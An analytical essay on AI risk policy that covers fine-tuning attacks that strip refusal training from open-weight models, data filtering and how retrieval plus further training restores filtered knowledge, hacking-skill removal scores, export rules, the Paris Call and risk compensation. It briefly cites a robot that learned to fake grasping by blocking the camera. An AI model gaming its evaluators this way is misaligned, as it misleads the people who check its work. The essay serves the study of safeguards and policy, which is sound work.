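The answer to the first question was no. In biology, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one test and worse on the others, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". Hacking practice barely improved the altered model. In simulated company networks it solved nothing without hints, mainly because it managed its time badly and gave up on promising approaches, which are general weaknesses rather than gaps in hacking knowledge. On the second question, other open models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

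Wallace and colleagues overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to rival open models by giving extra training only to gpt-oss. They may also have understated the model's overall risk, because they had little training data and used simple tools. The harder problem is that attackers can combine a model from 2025 with methods that nobody had invented when OpenAI tested it. Even so, testing a model after extra training is a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the released version refuses, because attackers will not use that version without modifying it.

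### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so users can easily undo the training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep knowledge about biological threats out of the model by filtering its training data. Their stricter method discarded every document containing at least two words from a list connected with such threats, about 8% to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

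Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats, then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on 305 million tokens of that kind of text. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models still did badly on questions about biological threats after 10,000 steps, and their general abilities were no worse than those of an unfiltered model.

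Filtering has a different weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it, so an attacker can restore some of a filtered model's missing ability by connecting it to a search engine. Another method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the passages.

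The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, but good training material may be. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of biology texts and questions that had cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need more dangerous material. The researchers also stress that their models were small and weak, and that they tested them only on multiple-choice questions and similar exercises about fairly harmless facts.

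OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible, since a model can presumably learn a fact from the remaining half of the documents.

### Does the cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro matter?

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at hacking during training, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept the ordinary programming exercises.

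It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To solve a task, the model had to exploit the flaw to run code of its choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
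| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The cut is small for an attacker. Without it, the score would have risen 57 points above K3's, so the cut removed about a sixth of the gain. A determined user might recover even that by trying more often. If every failure were due to chance, the published model would need just over four attempts to match what the uncut version did in three. If the failures came from tasks the published model can't do, extra attempts wouldn't help, and the cut would protect a few kinds of software completely. The failures are probably a mix of both.

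The comparison with DeepSeek is more favourable to the removal. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On this test, the uncut model would have been about five points ahead of DeepSeek's, while the published one is about five points behind, so the removal kept the release from raising the level of open models. Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro is also behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months.

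That standard guards against Moonshot's release making things worse, but it does nothing about the level that open models have already reached. If DeepSeek's next model solves 90% of the tasks, Moonshot could publish one that solves 89% and still keep its promise. Filtering may also be less useful for hacking than for biology. Knowledge about dangerous viruses comes from a small share of documents, whereas much of the skill of hacking lies in reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted its model to do well. Still, Moonshot seems to have lost little by making the cut, and if every developer of open models made a larger one, attackers would have to wait longer for a model as good as the uncut version.

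### What openness is worth

Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open weights to weigh against these risks. Hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sending private records to its developer. Researchers can study a model's inner workings and repeat old experiments, which is difficult with hosted models once a company retires them. Users can decide what a model should and should not do. And if software is built on many different models, one flaw is less likely to affect all of it. Some of these benefits are partial, since weights alone do not show what data a developer used, and only a few companies would still make the chips.

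Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that more organisations can use them to check their own software, including old programs that nobody examines. Removing hacking skill from a model takes away some of this benefit, because defenders may need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious.

The release of Kimi K3 started a dispute about whether open weights are good for the AI industry. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". He thinks open weights discourage companies from investing in better models, and that the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure.

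Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that making a product cheap does not nationalise it. The free operating system Linux copies many functions of Windows, yet private companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing industry on it. He argues that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth the extra price.

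Stout is right that free software doesn't lead to state control, but his argument about investment overlooks that customers may value the research behind a new model and still prefer a free copy of its results. Patents exist because of this problem. Moonshot also allegedly built its model by collecting Claude's answers to millions of questions, and Linux's programmers did not build it from Windows in this way. But American companies have enormously increased their spending on AI since 2023 with open models only months behind, so Ball's fear has not come true so far. Ball also works for a company that sells access to closed models. People who think frontier AI is the main danger might even welcome slower investment, so his argument is a reason to restrict open weights only for those who want the frontier to move quickly.

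Moonshot may have partly practical reasons for publishing K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had too little computing power to serve them. Once the weights are public, other companies can run K3 on their own chips. Stout notes that Ball himself calls China's preference for open models partly an unintended result of US export controls.

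### Why US export rules leave out published weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first export rule for model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their weights had been published. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a customer abroad, but not to post them online.

Published files are difficult to contain, and the department also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because an adversary who could download the better model would have no reason to steal the worse one. The exemption was a marginal-risk test written into law, so each stronger open release would also have freed more closed models from control. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and Reddie reports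 that it is not enforcing the part about weights.

Restricting published weights would also be legally difficult. American courts have treated computer code as speech, as in the dispute over encryption. Stout adds that export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and that the president's emergency powers over foreign trade don't extend to informational materials. Courts relied on the exception for informational materials in 2020 when they blocked some restrictions on TikTok. After Washington accused Moonshot of copying Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction the company and add it to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to a foreign firm. Being on the list would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone in the United States from downloading K3.

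## What do leaky measures signal, and can they do harm?

Sanctions on Moonshot would not remove K3 from anyone's computer, but they would show other Chinese laboratories what Washington is prepared to do to companies it accuses of copying American models. A control can block people, but they also draw conclusions from it, and some of those conclusions can make things worse.

### Cheap and costly signals

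In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree can help someone get a job even if the course taught them nothing useful. Employers cannot see ability directly, but able people find a degree easier to get, so having one is evidence of ability. The signal works only because getting a degree is hard enough that less able people don't find it worthwhile.

Governments have a similar problem, since any of them can say it takes AI risk seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers think there is a 50% chance that a particular government means it. If 90% of serious governments and 80% of unserious ones would sign a declaration, a signature raises the estimate only to 53%. If a measure is so expensive that only 10% of unserious governments would adopt it, but 90% of serious ones still would, adoption raises the estimate to 90%.

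A leaky measure can therefore be a convincing signal. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past the US export controls, but the controls have also cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia lost most of those sales, though upsetting one of the country's largest companies also hurts the government politically.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article. A government can sink costs by spending money now, for example on inspectors, or tie its hands by making it harder to back out later. The AI Overwatch Act would tie the government's hands, because a president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would first have to get the law changed.

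### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and alert each other to serious incidents. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company a lot of room to decide how much testing to support.

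The firmest promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This promise doesn't cover models whose weights have been published. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they don't commit to any particular step against it.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the initial signatories. The Dutch list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

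The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version leaves out that one word. This matters because breaking a promise has much greater consequences when outsiders can check it.

Signing the Call is easy, so it is weak evidence that a government or company will make real sacrifices. Refusing to sign can be more informative: with the invented numbers above, a refusal would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. But governments may refuse for unrelated reasons. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive international decisions. Washington has also taken much harder steps than signing a declaration, such as cutting off foreign users from Fable 5. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to who will restrain AI.

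The Call does constrain its signatories a little. If OpenAI or Anthropic turned out to have no way of stopping a training run, critics could cite the public promise the company had broken.

### Reversals

A signal also loses value if people expect the government to change its mind. Suppose a cloud company can spend $10 million to comply with a new rule, which would save it $40 million in penalties if the rule lasts. Complying is worth the cost only if the company thinks the rule has more than a 25% chance of lasting. Each time the government reverses a rule, the company lowers its estimate for this rule and later ones.

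The United States has reversed its policies on the H20, the H200 and Fable 5. Chatham House thinks this volatility confuses markets and undermines cooperation on safety. It gives other examples from the same few months. In June an executive order asked companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, reportedly down from 90 after lobbying. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, while Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos.

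Reversing a control can leave a government with the disadvantages of both imposing it and lifting it. The H20 ban gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and lifting it suggested to American companies that lobbying against controls might be worthwhile.

Some reversals do little damage to a government's credibility because the reason for them is clear. The government lifted the Fable 5 controls once tests showed that the jailbreak was minor. But the H200 decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping, which suggests that Beijing can bargain over the controls. A government can protect its credibility by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a rule.

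### Building something to use later

Even a rule that misses many of its targets needs people to run it, and those people could later run a stricter one. Winter and Bullock (2026) base their strategy in *Radical Optionality* on building this kind of capacity early. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but to spend almost unlimited money on the ability to regulate it well. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that competent institutions take years to build. A government that waits until the danger is obvious would have to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write laws all at once.

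Their first priority is to get information from companies, which would publish what they safely can and report the sensitive details to a government office. The office would gain experience in handling them. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule like this, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The rule lapsed after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

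They also want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another one to cover such models.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from a less optimistic view of AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier development. He asks what would have to remain true for governments to be able to halt it later. The halt he describes would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rival countries inspect each other. Some developments would make such a halt much harder, and some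 of these could not be reversed.

| Development | How hard to reverse, according to Barnett | What governments could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Find stockpiles, fight smuggling, put location checks on new chips |
| Many more factories make advanced chips | Difficult | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines |
| Better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models | Almost impossible | Little, short of restricting research |
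| Somebody publishes a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Require reports on capabilities, so that officials know in time |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Start exchanging information about data centres |

On this view, chip controls look better than their effect on China's computing power alone would suggest. Even if smugglers sometimes defeat a location check, a government still knows where most chips are. Barnett admits that nobody can identify when a halt becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution at any time, since nobody could show that it was too early. This reasoning is more persuasive for measures that impose a small burden than for those that impose a large one.

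### Powers that stay

The main objection to building powers for later use is that governments rarely give them up. In November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the act until it passed a permanent law in 2000.

Winter and Bullock accept that regulatory regimes tend to persist, and use this as an argument against strict rules now. The argument also applies to their own proposal, because an office that collects reports will probably look for more to do. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about giving unaccountable officials power over such an important technology, so they propose limiting what the legislature delegates and keeping the agencies under the supervision of Congress and the White House.

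Temporary powers sometimes end. Congress repeatedly extended an expiring power over business records in the 2001 Patriot Act, but let it lapse in 2020. In American AI policy, rules have so far been more likely to disappear than to become permanent. The Biden reporting rule never took effect, and the export rule on model weights lasted about four months before the Commerce Department announced plans to withdraw it. The risk is probably greatest for powers that security agencies value for other purposes, such as monitoring internet traffic. A requirement to report test results is much less tempting to misuse.

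### False security

People who believe a measure protects them may take fewer precautions of their own. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) examines how this could happen with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers may think a system is safer than it is, as when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A technique may also work on today's systems and fail on stronger ones. And a company may do apparent safety research mainly to improve its reputation or avoid regulation.

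Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft failed to tame its Bing chatbot in early 2023, because the chatbot's alarming behaviour made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. They recommend outside audits, plain statements about which future systems a technique might not work on, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model.

How much complacency would cancel the benefit of a measure? Let r be the share of harm that the measure prevents, and x the proportional increase in harm because people become less careful. The harm that remains is (1 − r)(1 + x), so the measure still helps as long as

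x < r / (1 − r).

A measure that prevents half the harm is worth having unless it makes people careless enough to double the remaining harm. If it prevents only 5%, an increase of just over 5% in the remaining harm cancels the benefit. False security is therefore a bigger worry for the leakiest measures, especially if officials describe them as strong.

### What happened with seat belts

Economists have argued for half a century about how large x is for car safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman, of the University of Chicago, studied the American safety standards of the 1960s, which required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks, which offset virtually all of the benefit. His data over time suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did.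 Economists now call the drivers' response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

Later work found a much smaller effect. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman's data included many deaths involving vehicles that the standards did not cover. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers did compensate, but that this caused far fewer deaths than the devices prevented. In a 2003 paper comparing seat-belt use across American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that wearing one made people drive more carelessly.

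The size of the benefit helps to explain this. The US highway safety agency estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a car by about 45%. By the formula above, careless driving would have to increase deaths by 82% to cancel that benefit, and wearing a belt is unlikely to make people drive that much more carelessly.

Racing drivers may be a better comparison for AI companies. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, though injuries still fell. Racing drivers gain something from every extra risk and think about risk constantly. AI companies also compete and deliberately decide how much risk to accept, but unlike racing drivers, they would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster.

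### The dangerous valley

That difference between private and public risk creates what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer will not release it, because a disaster would ruin the company. If it is very safe, releasing it is good for everyone. In between, it may be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else.

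Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and that society, including the developer, would gain $3 billion. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.5 billion | No | 0 |
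| 10% | +$0.5 billion | Yes | −$7 billion |
| 2% | +$0.9 billion | Yes | +$1 billion |

The developer will release at any risk below 20%, but society benefits from release only if the risk is below 3%. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% therefore leads the developer to release and leaves society $7 billion worse off. A safeguard that cut the risk to 2% would make release worthwhile for society.

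Safeguards affect release decisions. A broad biology classifier let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner, though that does not put Fable 5 in the valley.

The valley matters only if the developer would have withheld the model without the safeguard. If competition would have led it to release the model anyway at a 30% risk, society's expected loss would have been $27 billion, and the first safeguard reduces that loss by $20 billion. So the case against imperfect safeguards is weaker the more willing a developer is to release a risky model without them.

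Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release that is too risky for society, and strong protection of weights so that reckless people cannot steal them. Liability would also help, because a developer that bore a third of the damage instead of a twentieth would release the model only if the risk were below 3%, and the valley would disappear. The Paris Call asks governments to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth, so for the largest harms liability can narrow the valley but not close it.

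### Crowding out and the honest

A weak rule can take the place of a better one. Suppose a weak rule would prevent 10% of some harm and a strong one 60%, and the strong one has a 20% chance of passing if the weak one isn't passed first. Waiting for the strong rule prevents 12% of the harm on average. Passing the weak rule first does better unless it cuts the strong rule's chance to below 4%. So reformers can usually accept a weak rule unless it blocks the strong one. The House draft that would override state AI laws for three years would be such a case if its federal duties were weaker than the state ones it replaced. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want far stricter rules should support the rules they propose in the meantime, because a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon.

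A rule that only honest companies obey may also drive customers to the others. Suppose careful developers serve 90% of users at one unit of risk per user, and careless ones serve 10% at three units, for an average of 1.2. A rule cuts the careful developers' risk to 0.8 but makes their products so inconvenient that 10% of all users switch to careless developers, raising the average to 1.24. If only 5% had switched, the average would have fallen to 1.13, so it matters a great deal how much a rule inconveniences legitimate users.

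Leaks also give enforcers a reason to ask for more power. Barnett describes how this would work under a compute threshold. By various estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, and the training time stays the same, a single chip would be enough after about eight years at the lower rate and a little over two at the higher one. To keep up, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, restricting research, and regularly interviewing researchers about their work. If monitoring failed, governments might have to switch off chips altogether.

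Barnett sees this as a reason to act before dangerous models exist, though people who worry about surveillance could reasonably see it as a reason not to start. Legislators can limit the problem by deciding in advance the smallest cluster they would ever monitor, and accepting that smaller ones will go unmonitored.

### Postponed failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can do harm even when it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With it she will climb higher and die when she falls, instead of breaking a few bones. Giving her the chalk is a mistake. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

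1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later. They suggest defining this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They exempt ordinary precautions. Locking a door does not make burglaries more powerful over time, whereas AI systems keep improving while the safeguards hold.

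Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that all safeguards depend on fallible people and devices. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection because it takes ever more precision, whereas causing damage takes none. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happened, the worse the result.

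Other measures would limit the damage from a failure, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would help much against the worst disasters, and argue that it could backfire by making the timing of failure less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average date is still year five, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2, or 34 units. They allow that some measures, like handles on the cliff, both prevent falls and soften them, and might be worth having.

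A third reply is that the argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but doing so is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that with AI we cannot be sure later disasters will happen regardless, since an early one might lead people to prevent them.

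This reply seems to me the weak point in their argument, because it depends on people learning from an early failure. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and a later one a million. Let w be the chance that the early failure leads people to prevent the later one, and q the chance that they prevent it if safeguards stop the early failure. The expected deaths are 10,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000,000 without the safeguards and (1 − q) × 1,000,000 with them. So the safeguards increase expected deaths only if w is more than one percentage point higher than q. Yet elsewhere Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn from failures fast enough to keep up with AI. If they are right, w is low, and a small disaster would do little to prevent a larger one.

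The evidence is mixed on which is higher. Japan tightened its export law only after the Toshiba affair became public, and Bing's misbehaviour worried people in a way that warnings had not. But Project Glasswing began without an attack to prompt it. Maintainers were slow to fix the flaws it found, which suggests that q is not very high either.

The argument also applies to some measures much more than others. It applies most to safeguards that let a company sell a stronger model than it would otherwise dare to. Chip controls and delays in publishing weights don't help anyone build more powerful AI, and they withhold things that would. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some research as possible consequences of their view.
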